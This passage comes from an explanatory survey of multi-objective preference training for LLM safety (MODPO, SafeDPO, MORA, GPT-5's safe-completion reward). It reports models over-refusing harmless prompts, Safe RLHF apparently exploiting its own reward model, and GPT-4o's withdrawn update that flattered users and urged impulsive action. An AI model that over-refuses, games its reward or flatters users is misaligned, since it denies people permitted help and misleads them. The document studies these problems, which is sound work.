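The margin reverses the average direction of training. If $\beta$ is 1, DPO ends up multiplying the odds of the harmful answer by 2.7, while MODPO divides them by the same factor.

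However, the margin can't reverse an individual label. A label that favours the harmful answer still pushes the policy towards it, but very weakly. The policy turns towards the refusal because the margin amplifies the 27% of labels that favour it. If every rater had chosen the harmful answer, MODPO would never turn the policy towards the refusal. This agrees with the theory, because unanimous choices imply an infinite helpfulness gap, which no finite harmlessness score can outweigh. When each pair has only one label, MODPO relies on the network to combine information from similar pairs with opposite labels.

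### Where the margin comes from

In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues first ran DPO on harmlessness pairs, then used the resulting model's log-ratios as the harmlessness score for the margin. The final model therefore learned from two sets of pairs, without a separate reward network or reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that pairs can express a weighted trade-off if the developer knows which standard each label follows and chooses the weight.

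Zhou and colleagues trained a series of models from Alpaca-7B, with helpfulness weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. They used about 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, which contains provocative prompts and separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one test, two existing reward models relabelled the pairs and scored the finished policies. MODPO achieved combinations of the two scores at least as good as those from reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. It generally did better on helpfulness, while reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness. They suggest reinforcement learning did better there because a policy can easily discover refusal by trial and error.

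MODPO also beat a simpler method that mixed the two sets of pairs and weighted their DPO losses. Each MODPO model took 4.0 GPU hours, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. The results were similar in a test with the original human labels, where GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness and GPT-4 judged harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues didn't run a human evaluation.

MODPO can work even when a coin flip decides which reply is preferred. Such labels imply equal scores, so the margin alone determines the optimum. Zhou and colleagues used this to train models on rule-based rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness. In that case, pairwise training is only a convenient way to optimise a reward that came from elsewhere. A successful MODPO run therefore doesn't by itself show that the preference pairs contained the developer's goal.

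### Swapping pairs with unsafe winners

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) aims to apply a safety limit to every reply instead of weighing safety against helpfulness. It uses helpfulness pairs in which each reply is also labelled safe or unsafe. If the more helpful reply is safe, it keeps the pair unchanged. If only the less helpful reply is safe, it swaps the two, so that the safe reply becomes the preferred one. If both are unsafe, it discards the pair. It then runs standard DPO on the resulting pairs.

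For the malware request, SafeDPO reverses a label that prefers the program to a refusal. Between two refusals, the more helpful one is still preferred. SafeDPO therefore aims for the most helpful safe reply, a sensible rule that a strict safety-first ranking misses. Unlike Safe RLHF, it doesn't need any comparisons for harmlessness.

The loss also has an optional margin $\Delta$ for pairs of a safe and an unsafe reply:

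$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_{\text{safe}})-\ell_\theta(y_{\text{unsafe}})] - \Delta\big).$$

Kim and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 and the margin $\Delta$ to 10 in their main experiments. Without the margin, the push on a pair would drop from 0.50 to 0.05 once the safe reply's log-ratio led by about 30. With it, the push stays above 0.50 until the lead reaches 100. *BSO* (2026), a later paper on safety alignment, calls the margin a heuristic because it doesn't follow from the training objective. But Kim and colleagues prove that it leaves the optimum unchanged, since the ideal gap between a safe and an unsafe reply is already infinite.

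### What the SafeDPO theorem assumes

The proof starts by giving every unsafe reply a reward of minus infinity. The optimal policy then never produces one, and it weighs the safe replies by helpfulness as usual. Kim and colleagues approach this ideal by subtracting a penalty $C$ from the reward of each unsafe reply and letting $C$ grow. They assume that helpfulness rewards stay within some range and that, for every prompt, the reference model gives safe replies a total probability of at least some positive $\delta$. To keep the probability of unsafe replies below $\epsilon$, it is enough to have

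$$C \ge (r_{\max}-r_{\min}) + \beta\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

With a reward range of 4, $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that replies safely at least 10% of the time, a penalty of about 10.8 keeps unsafe replies below 1%. The assumption about $\delta$ is mild, because a language model has some probability of refusing any given request.

The other half of the proof shows that the reordered pairs have the same loss as pairs from raters who followed the modified reward. This assumes that the helpfulness labels fit the Bradley–Terry model and that the safety labels are correct. A wrong safety label may turn a good answer into the losing reply.

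The result is about the optimum, so it doesn't guarantee that a network trained on a finite dataset will never give an unsafe reply. The SafeDPO rule would also have dropped the 35% of pairs in Llama 2's safety data in which both replies were unsafe. If every sampled reply to a prompt is unsafe, the policy gets no direct training on it, even though that prompt may be one of the most dangerous.

### Results and over-refusal

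Kim and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. Existing cost and reward models produced the scores in the table's first two results columns. On the helpfulness scale, the supervised model scores 0 and the model trained with DPO on helpfulness labels scores 10. The last two columns show results on XSTest, judged by GPT-5.1. *BSO* describes SACPO as first aligning a model for helpfulness and then realigning it for safety.

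| Training | Harmless replies | Helpfulness | Harmless on unsafe XSTest prompts | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 37.6% | 10.0 | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 75.7% | 0.5 | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| DPO, unsafe winners removed | 49.8% | 9.1 | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| SACPO | 89.6% | 2.8 | 86.0% | 2.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 4.2 | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 4.6 | 100% | 12.4% |

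SafeDPO was the safest method and took about 23 minutes to train. Safe RLHF took almost ten hours, including the time to train its reward and cost models. Human evaluators found little difference between the two methods. They labelled 94.3% of SafeDPO's replies and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's as safe, and about half of each as helpful.

The swapped pairs account for most of the safety gain. When Kim and colleagues also added the margin of 10 to the version that removes pairs with unsafe winners, the resulting model gave harmless replies 62% of the time, compared with 97% for SafeDPO, which trains on the same pairs plus the swapped ones.

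In a similar test, a margin was added to DPO on the original helpfulness pairs, where it had to overcome labels that favoured unsafe replies. This gives the MODPO loss with a harmlessness score that has only two values. As the margin rose from 0 to 10, the share of harmless replies rose only from 39% to 52%. At 10, a pair whose label favours the unsafe reply has almost no effect on training, whereas SafeDPO uses the same pair to train the model towards safety. MODPO's margins come from a graded score, so this wasn't a test of MODPO itself, but it suggests that the reversal in the malware example may be hard to achieve in practice.

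The main drawback of SafeDPO is over-refusal. It fully or partly refused 31 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, compared with eight for Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the strict constraint, which may make the model cautious about prompts that resemble dangerous ones. But a helpful answer to a harmless prompt is safe, so the ideal policy in their theorem would not need to refuse. A more likely cause is that the dataset has too few pairs in which a refusal is the rejected reply to a harmless prompt that looks dangerous. Mu and colleagues found the same gap in their human labels, and adding a safety label to each reply doesn't supply the missing pairs.

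The helpfulness scores also need careful interpretation. For a test prompt about how to get away with abusing a pet, Kim and colleagues told their human evaluators to label instructions for doing so as helpful but harmful, and a reply about managing frustration as harmless but not helpful. But the PKU-SafeRLHF annotators often labelled the second kind of reply as helpful. If helpfulness labels already favour safe replies, the two objectives conflict less, and a method can look better at balancing them than it is.

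The choice of scoring model changes the result even more. When Kim and colleagues used scoring models almost identical to those Safe RLHF had trained against, Safe RLHF scored 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO only 1.3. That advantage disappeared with other scoring models and GPT-based judges, so Safe RLHF had probably exploited quirks of its own reward model. Pairwise methods avoid this risk because they don't optimise against a separate score, except when they use one for a margin.

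Cherednichenko and Klypa also found over-refusal when they tested SafeDPO on their eight model families. SafeDPO was about as harmless as the best methods, but it refused harmless requests more often and gave worse answers to ordinary ones. IPO rarely over-refused, but it improved safety only slightly.

The margin in their own method, Suan, works in the opposite direction to SafeDPO's. It reduces the push on a pair once the policy favours the preferred reply, and even when the two replies are equally likely, the push is only 0.27. Training less on pairs the model already ranks correctly may be one reason Suan over-refuses less, along with its penalty on drift.

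### Conflict in the prompts and in the pairs

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, blame part of the trade-off between safety and helpfulness on separate datasets. A model can answer a typical dangerous prompt safely but has little chance to be useful, so DPO on safety data can succeed by teaching a stock refusal. They sampled up to 64 replies to each safety prompt and found that over 30% had the lowest helpfulness score. Drawing more samples didn't raise the best scores much.

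They then trained a Llama 3 model on safety prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and helpfulness prompts from HelpSteer2. Helpfulness is the win rate against the supervised model, so 50% means no change. For the last two rows, they chose each pair from 16 sampled replies.

| Training | Harmless replies | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO on safety | 90.4% | 35.9% |
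| DPO on helpfulness | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| DPO on the two objectives in sequence | 99.8% | 39.6% |
| DPO on both together | 99.5% | 54.4% |

Training on both improved safety and helpfulness over the supervised model, although helpfulness was 14 points lower than with helpfulness data alone. With 64 samples per prompt, joint training gave almost the same result.

Huang and colleagues' remedy, MORA, rewrites prompts so that they contain more than one kind of request. In an invented example, a user asks for ransomware to test a school's backups and also asks how to restore the files. A stock refusal would leave the second question unanswered. The researchers generate several rewrites of each prompt, sample replies to each rewrite, and keep the rewrites for which some replies satisfy all the objectives and others don't. They report an average gain of 4.6% over their baselines when training on the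 objectives together, and gains of 5% to 12.4% on single objectives when training in sequence.

This supports the idea that better data can reduce the trade-off, but the conflict remains for someone who only wants ransomware. MORA's pairing rule also leaves out a useful comparison, between a bare refusal and a helpful one. When MORA aims to improve helpfulness under a safety constraint, the preferred reply is the most helpful safe one and the rejected reply is the least helpful unsafe one. A bare refusal is safe, so it can never be the rejected reply, and the policy learns less about tone and usefulness than it would from comparing the two kinds of refusal.

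Another approach is to remove pairs on which the objectives disagree. This makes the labels consistent but removes the information about when one objective should take priority over the other. In the malware example, the harmful answer has the higher combined reward if the weight on helpfulness is above 0.75, and the refusal does if the weight is below that. A reply that is both more helpful and more harmless has the higher combined reward at every weight between 0 and 1, so a dataset of only such pairs gives the same labels whether the developer cares mostly about safety or mostly about helpfulness.

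Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, keep conflicting pairs and choose which labels to collect. Their method, OGC-DPO, decides separately whether to collect a helpfulness label and a harmlessness label for the same pair. It prioritizes labels that the policy is likely to get wrong and that would change it in a new direction. Suppose the policy prefers a refusal with 90% confidence, and the method estimates that raters would choose it 30% of the time for helpfulness and 95% for harmlessness. The helpfulness label is the better one to collect, because the policy differs from the estimate by 60 points on helpfulness and five on harmlessness.

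Vu and colleagues tested this with 1,800 labels on PKU-SafeRLHF, using new replies from the policy in each of six rounds. The table compares it with random selection and with APO, an existing method that chooses uncertain pairs. Each cell gives the average reward, followed by the reward on the worse of the two objectives.

| Model | Random selection | APO | OGC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.37 / 5.43 | 8.61 / 1.96 | 10.72 / 6.74 |
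| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.27 / 3.79 | 7.87 / 5.30 | 8.71 / 7.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.42 / 8.54 | 8.98 / 7.64 | 9.66 / 9.13 |

OGC-DPO did best in every row of the results table, with its largest gains on the weaker objective. Random selection had a higher average than APO for all three models, so choosing uncertain pairs without regard to the objective can be worse than choosing pairs at random. On datasets with four or five objectives, the methods' average rewards were within about one point of one another. The reported variation comes from repeating the evaluation, not the training, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

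### What each method adds to the pairs

These methods all change the information the policy learns from the preference pairs, or add a second source of information. The table includes model merging, which combines separately trained models.

| Method | Used besides one set of pairs | Changing the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| MODPO | Second set of pairs or a reward model, plus a weight | New training run for each weight |
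| SafeDPO | Safe-or-unsafe label for each reply, plus a margin | New labels and retraining |
| Suan | Penalty on each reply's drift | Retraining |
| MORA | Safety classifier, helpfulness scores and rewritten prompts | New data and retraining |
| OGC-DPO | Separate labels for each objective, plus a rule for buying them | Retraining |
| Model merging | A model for each objective, plus a mixing weight | New mixing weight, no retraining |

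Preference pairs are enough for a weighted trade-off between objectives if developers have pairs for each objective and can choose a weight. A safety limit also requires knowing whether each reply is safe, because both replies in a pair can be unsafe. SafeDPO gets this information from its labels. Methods that approximate Safe RLHF's limit on average cost are more complex. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes an earlier method that used trained reward and cost models to regenerate the preference data before running DPO.

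### Changing the balance after training

Suppose a developer has trained one model, $\pi_h$, for helpfulness and another, $\pi_s$, for harmlessness, from the same reference model and with the same $\beta$. If both are optimal, the best policy for a helpfulness weight of $\alpha$ is

$$\pi_\alpha(y\mid x) \propto \pi_h(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\;\pi_s(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha}.$$

In the malware example, if the reference model gives the harmful answer half the time, the helpfulness model gives it 73% of the time and the harmlessness model 5%. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the formula gives 27%, which is exactly the MODPO optimum. The developer can change $\alpha$ without any training. However, the formula applies to whole replies, while language models generate one token at a time. The developer would also have to run both models for every conversation.

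Merging avoids the second drawback by averaging the two networks' weights into a single model. This is only an approximation, because a network's probabilities don't change in a simple way as its weights move from one model's to the other's. When Zhou and colleagues merged two DPO models this way, the results were consistently worse than MODPO's. Liang and colleagues' preference vectors use the same principle. Each vector is a change in the network's weights associated with one objective, and the developer decides how much of each to add. Their good results against Safe RLHF suggest that merging can still work well.

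A developer could use a mixing weight to offer a stricter model to children and a more permissive one to security researchers, after checking each setting for refusals and harmful replies. Changing the weight can't change the standard annotators used to separate safe replies from unsafe ones, and it can't add a quality that neither model learned. If both models scold, every mixture may scold too, and the developer will need new pairs that compare scolding refusals with kinder ones.

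## GPT-5's reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI multiplied a reply's helpfulness score by its safety score, so a reply with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) calls this method safe-completion training. In a weighted trade-off, by contrast, high helpfulness can offset harm, whether developers build the trade-off into a reward, a DPO margin or a mixture of two networks.

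### Why refusing or complying isn't enough

OpenAI's earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with o3, which was trained with refusals, and two versions of a question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The first version reads like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The second asks for the same details but sounds a little more suspicious, and o3 refused in one sentence.

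This is a dual-use request, because the user could be preparing a firework display or an attack. An honest user and a dangerous one can type the same words, so reading the prompt more carefully won't always distinguish them. According to *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), training models to reason about malicious intent only partially reduces over-refusal.

GPT-5 declined to give the specifications requested in the first version of the question. It then pointed the user to professional standards, manufacturers' data and certified equipment, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. This response gives an attacker very little help, though someone organising a legitimate display could use much of it.

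OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, a model refused any prompt that seemed to ask for advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, the decision depends on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm. A model may now give a broad overview of well-known methods of car theft, for example, but not detailed instructions. If the user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

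### Three response modes and two scores

Training starts with supervised examples. A reasoning model receives a prompt together with the relevant safety policy, consults the policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model removes examples with unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone. OpenAI had used this procedure, called deliberative alignment, for o3, with instructions to either comply or refuse. Safe-completion training has three options:

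- A direct answer, for a harmless request.
- A safe completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail, for content that the policy restricts but doesn't prohibit.
- A refusal with redirection, which gives a brief reason and constructive alternatives, for a request that the model can't safely fulfil even in part.

In the reinforcement-learning stage, two reward models score each reply from 0 to 1. The safety score $s$ is 1 for a reply that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for a minor or borderline one. The helpfulness score $h$ is high if the reply does well on either of two kinds of helpfulness. Direct helpfulness means doing what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness means supporting the user's wellbeing and underlying goals, through relevant alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The reward is

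$$r = h \cdot s.$$

If $h$ measured only direct helpfulness, every refusal would score close to zero, so a considerate refusal would earn about the same reward as a curt one. Including indirect helpfulness lets a model that can't comply safely earn more by refusing well.

GPT-5's reward gives designers less direct control over tone than the rule-based rewards of Mu and colleagues, which gave judgmental language its own weight. In GPT-5's case, a scolding refusal loses reward only if the helpfulness model has learned to score it lower. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach, leaving the decision to refuse unchanged and making the refusal more explanatory and constructive.

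### Adding and multiplying the same scores

The table applies several formulas to invented scores for four replies to a dangerous request. The borderline answer is useful but contains slightly more detail than the policy allows.

| Reply | h | s | 2h + s | 2h + 20s | h × s | h × (s + 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 1.4 | 20.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
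| Refusal with alternatives | 0.7 | 1 | 2.4 | 21.4 | 0.7 | 1.05 |
| Borderline answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 19.6 | 0.72 | 1.12 |

With the sum $2h+s$, the harmful answer scores higher than the bare refusal, so a policy that rarely writes good alternatives could earn more reward by complying than by refusing. The product ranks the harmful answer last.

Raising the safety weight above 1.6 also corrects the order by putting the bare refusal ahead of the harmful answer. If the weight is only slightly above 1.6, the gap is small and the reference model's tendencies can outweigh it, so a developer who wants harmful answers to be rare will be tempted to choose a much larger weight. Above 12, however, the borderline answer falls behind the bare refusal, because a deduction of 0.1 for slightly too much detail lowers the reward by more than the whole difference between a useful reply and a nearly useless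 one. This encourages over-refusal.

A weight of 5 would avoid both problems for these four replies, so a sum can work if the developer finds the right range, which can take some trial and error. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a model that handles images and text with a weighted sum of safety, helpfulness and efficiency, minus a penalty for over-refusal. In early experiments with similar weights on safety and over-refusal, the model alternated between refusing too much and complying unsafely. The final version gives safety a much larger weight.

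When the reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, the penalty for a safety violation depends on how helpful the reply is. Lowering the safety score $s$ by 0.1 reduces the reward by 0.08 if the reply's helpfulness is 0.8, but only by 0.02 if it is 0.2. This suits dual-use requests, where a detailed answer has more potential for harm than a vague one.

Multiplication doesn't create a strict safety limit, though. The borderline answer scores slightly higher than the refusal with alternatives, and a complete answer with a safety score of 0.75 would score higher than both. Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to the safety policy, but whenever $s$ is above zero, a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. Llama 2's threshold, by contrast, stopped helpfulness from counting once safety fell too low.

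The last column of the table adds 0.5 to every safety score, which safety comparisons can't reveal. The harmful answer now earns 0.5 and the bare refusal 0.3, which reverses their order. OpenAI sets the level of the scores by defining 0 as violating a written policy and 1 as complying with it. Even so, the scorer has to be accurate near zero. If it gave the harmful answer a safety score of 0.3 instead of 0, that answer would earn more than the bare refusal.

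The helpfulness scale also needs to give a bare refusal a score above 0. If it scored exactly 0, its reward would be 0, the same as the harmful answer's, and the policy would have no reason to prefer refusing unless it could write a more helpful refusal.

### Getting a product out of pairwise scores

A reward model fitted to preference pairs can supply the missing level if a developer chooses a reply to compare against. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) call a reply "good" if raters would prefer it to a reference reply. For harmlessness, the reference can be a stock response such as "I can't answer that". Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reply with score $r$ is good with probability $\sigma(r-r^{\text{ref}})$, where $r^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference reply's score. Both scores contain the same unknown constant for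 the prompt, so it cancels.

Wang and colleagues want a policy that favours replies in proportion to how likely they are to be good:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;p(\text{good}\mid x,y)^{1/\beta}.$$

The optimum of the usual objective multiplies the reference model's probability by $e^{u/\beta}$, where $u$ is the reward. The two expressions match if $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the reply is good. With a helpfulness score $r_h$ and a harmlessness score $r_s$, the reward for being good on both is

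$$u = \log\sigma\big(r_h-r_h^{\text{ref}}\big)+\log\sigma\big(r_s-r_s^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

This assumes that, for a given reply, raters' verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness are independent. The probability that a reply is judged both helpful and harmless is then the product of the two probabilities, and the logarithm of that product is the sum above. Adding the transformed scores therefore acts like requiring a reply to be both helpful and harmless.

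Wang and colleagues compare two replies, one that beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two properties and another that beats it 99% of the time on one property but only 45% on the other. The raw Bradley–Terry scores add up to the same total for both replies, so training on their sum wouldn't favour either. The chance of being good on both properties is 81% for the first reply and about 45% for the second, so with $\beta=1$ the transformed reward multiplies the first reply's probability relative to the second's by about 1.8.

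The transformation also limits the reward for improving a reply that is already good. Suppose one reply beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. At $\beta=1$, training on raw scores raises the second reply's probability relative to the first by a factor of 10, compared with 1.01 for transformed scores. Below the reference level, the transformed reward falls almost as fast as the raw score, so training still penalizes bad replies.

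OpenAI's reward is the product without the logarithm, so it penalizes harmful replies less. If we treat $h$ and $s$ for the table's first three replies as probabilities, assume that the reference model gives each reply one third, and set $\beta$ to 1, the logarithm of the product gives optimal probabilities of 0%, 22% and 78%. The product alone gives 24%, 29% and 48%. With the product alone, lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 would reduce the harmful answer's probability to about 0.1%. Most of this reduction depends on the refusal with alternatives, because the lower $\beta$ makes the bare refusal only about seven times as likely as the harmful answer.

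To test the transformation, Wang and colleagues fitted separate reward models to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, then used the scores to train a small version of PaLM 2, Google's language model. A reply counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. Training with the transformed sum produced wins more often than training with the best of nine weighted sums, however far the model had drifted from its starting point. The advantage appeared even at low drift, before the model could exploit many errors in the reward, which suggests that requiring it to do well on both properties itself helped.

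In a separate test on harmlessness alone, the model trained on raw scores often told users to consult a doctor, psychologist or other professional. Bai and colleagues had seen similar behavior in Anthropic's early models. The transformation made these referrals less common, presumably because they added little reward once a reply was harmless enough.

The reference reply is essential. When Wang and colleagues instead used a fixed reference score of zero for every prompt in a helpfulness test, the results were worse than with no transformation. A reference that is too low makes almost every reply look good, while one that is too high leaves the reward nearly unchanged. For the combined test, they chose references partly according to which weighted sum had worked best, so this method needs tuning as well. The reward model that judged the results was also trained on the same Anthropic pairs,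 so it could share mistakes with the models used for training.

### Writing the ranking as pairs

A developer can still use levels to decide which reply is better and then train on pairs. Among the table's first three replies, the product ranks the refusal with alternatives first, the bare refusal second and the harmful answer last, which gives three pairs. DPO can learn this order from the pairs, without the formula that produced the scores. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest ranking sampled replies by a combined reward when a method needs preference labels for several properties.

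Anthropic used a similar approach for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes prompts of varying harmfulness, each with several replies. Classifiers scored the replies for refusal, policy violations and helpfulness. If any reply violated the policy, Anthropic preferred the one that violated it least. Otherwise, it preferred the one that was more helpful and refused less. It then trained a preference model on the resulting pairs.

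This rule ranks the first three replies in the table in the same order as OpenAI's multiplied reward. But if the classifiers treat the borderline answer as a violation, the rule ranks it below even the bare refusal, while the multiplied reward ranks it first. Anthropic's rule also uses pairs of unsafe replies, which SafeDPO discards.

On internal tests with many harmful and borderline prompts, Anthropic reports 45% fewer unnecessary refusals in standard mode and 31% fewer with extended reasoning, compared with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had another model write replies that were as helpful as possible, and counted a refusal as unnecessary if at least one of those replies complied with the same prompt without violating the policy. The figures describe the whole model, so they don't isolate the effect of the pairs.

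*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains software agents using a judge that compares whole attempts at a task. The judge can rank refusing a harmful task at the start above stopping halfway through, a distinction that scalar rewards commonly miss, according to the paper. A designer who thought of this could still add the timing of the refusal to a scalar reward.

### OpenAI's tests

For a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in safety training. One learned to either refuse or comply, and the other learned to give safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence about the method.

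The researchers took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had every model answer each one four times. About two-thirds of the prompts concerned illicit behaviour. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, labelled each reply as safe or unsafe, and rated the safe replies for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones, though the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a full point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was more helpful and safer than o3 on every type of prompt, with safety higher by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

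The large gain on malicious prompts partly reflects the rating scale. A bare refusal gets 1 for helpfulness, one with safety advice gets 2, and one with relevant alternatives gets 3, so a model trained to add advice and alternatives should score higher than one trained only to refuse. The gain shows that training changed the refusals as intended, but it doesn't measure how much users valued the advice and alternatives.

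Yuan and colleagues also had a model rate the severity of unsafe replies without showing it OpenAI's policy. Safe-completion training shifted unsafe replies from moderate or high harm towards low or negligible harm. This is plausible given the reward, since a model that omits operational detail should do less damage when it misjudges a request. A model could also reduce the share of unsafe replies that are more harmful by adding many minor violations, but the shift also appeared when Yuan and colleagues counted all replies, including the safe ones.

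Biology is harder because a dangerous question can look like ordinary coursework. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two controlled models were about equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies, 14.7% were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

As an independent check on the automatic ratings, three to five people judged each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They didn't see OpenAI's policy or know which model had written which reply.

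| Model | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness verdicts were ties. In the controlled pair, the model trained with safe completions gave replies rated clearly unsafe a third less often than the other model, and GPT-5 Thinking gave them half as often as o3. When reviewers considered safety and helpfulness together, they also preferred the models trained with safe completions. These ratings make it less likely that the improvement came only from quirks of the automatic graders. However, OpenAI recruited the reviewers for their record on office-type work, and people without specialist knowledge could miss a dangerous technical detail.

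None of these tests compares multiplication with addition. Safe-completion training changed the supervised examples as well as the reward, and its helpfulness score gave credit for good refusals. A weighted sum with the same examples and scores might have worked as well. The controlled comparison supports the procedure as a whole, but the argument for multiplying rests mainly on the arithmetic.

OpenAI ran all these tests itself, and most of the scores came from model graders, which make mistakes. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced one score to requests to translate text with disallowed content. The grader penalized these translations even though OpenAI's policies allow them. The same mistake in a training reward would lower $s$ for permitted translations and encourage the model to refuse them.

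### Outside criticism and later models

In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful replies to 120 prompts, while GPT-4o gave 52 to the same prompts (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show*). The difference was clearest for questions about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The group blamed safe completions, which it considered less effective than the earlier refusals at preventing unsafe replies (MLex, 2025, *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says*).

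The test can't establish that cause, because GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in much more than their safety training. With 120 prompts, a difference of 11 could also be partly chance. But the test does show a gap in OpenAI's evidence, because the 9,000 prompts covered only illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, not self-harm. A partial answer about self-harm may be riskier than it looks, since general information that is harmless to most people could still hurt someone in crisis.

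OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model for such conversations on October 3, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%, which is also the company's own measurement.

Safe completions have since become more prominent in OpenAI's safety reports. The system card for GPT-5.6 listed its tests of difficult prompts under "Disallowed Content" and used a measure called "not_unsafe". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, uses the heading "Safe Completions" and reports a "safe completion rate". Despite its name, this rate measures only whether the model's reply and actions comply with policy. A model that simply refused every prompt would get a perfect score, so the measure corresponds to $s$ and leaves out $h$.

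OpenAI therefore measures over-refusal separately. It says Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and answers legitimate ones more helpfully, with fewer unnecessarily judgmental caveats. These results don't show that Astra's reward still multiplies helpfulness by safety, since other rewards could produce the same improvement.

The tests now also cover a model's actions when it uses software tools. The reward models for GPT-5 scored only the prompt and the final reply, so they would miss harmful actions by an agent that then wrote a harmless summary. Astra's training also takes more account of who is asking. OpenAI trained it to apply stricter limits when a user is known or predicted to be under 18, and to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The same reply can be acceptable for one user and a violation for another,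 so a safety score has to depend on the user as well as the text.

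## GPT-4o's sycophantic update and the effects of adding reward terms

In April 2025, OpenAI added a new term to the reward for GPT-4o, then withdrew the resulting model within days because it flattered ChatGPT's users. The new term had a sensible purpose, and OpenAI suspects that the trouble came from combining it with the other changes in the update. Being able to read and change each term in a reward may therefore not be enough to control how a model behaves.

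### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. The new model praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. This is sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes or feels even when that goes against the facts or good judgement. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

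OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, gives more detail. OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted set of reward signals for qualities such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

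OpenAI is much less certain about the cause than about the events. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the shift larger. Training a version without the thumbs signal would show how much that signal mattered, but neither post describes such a version or gives the reward weights.

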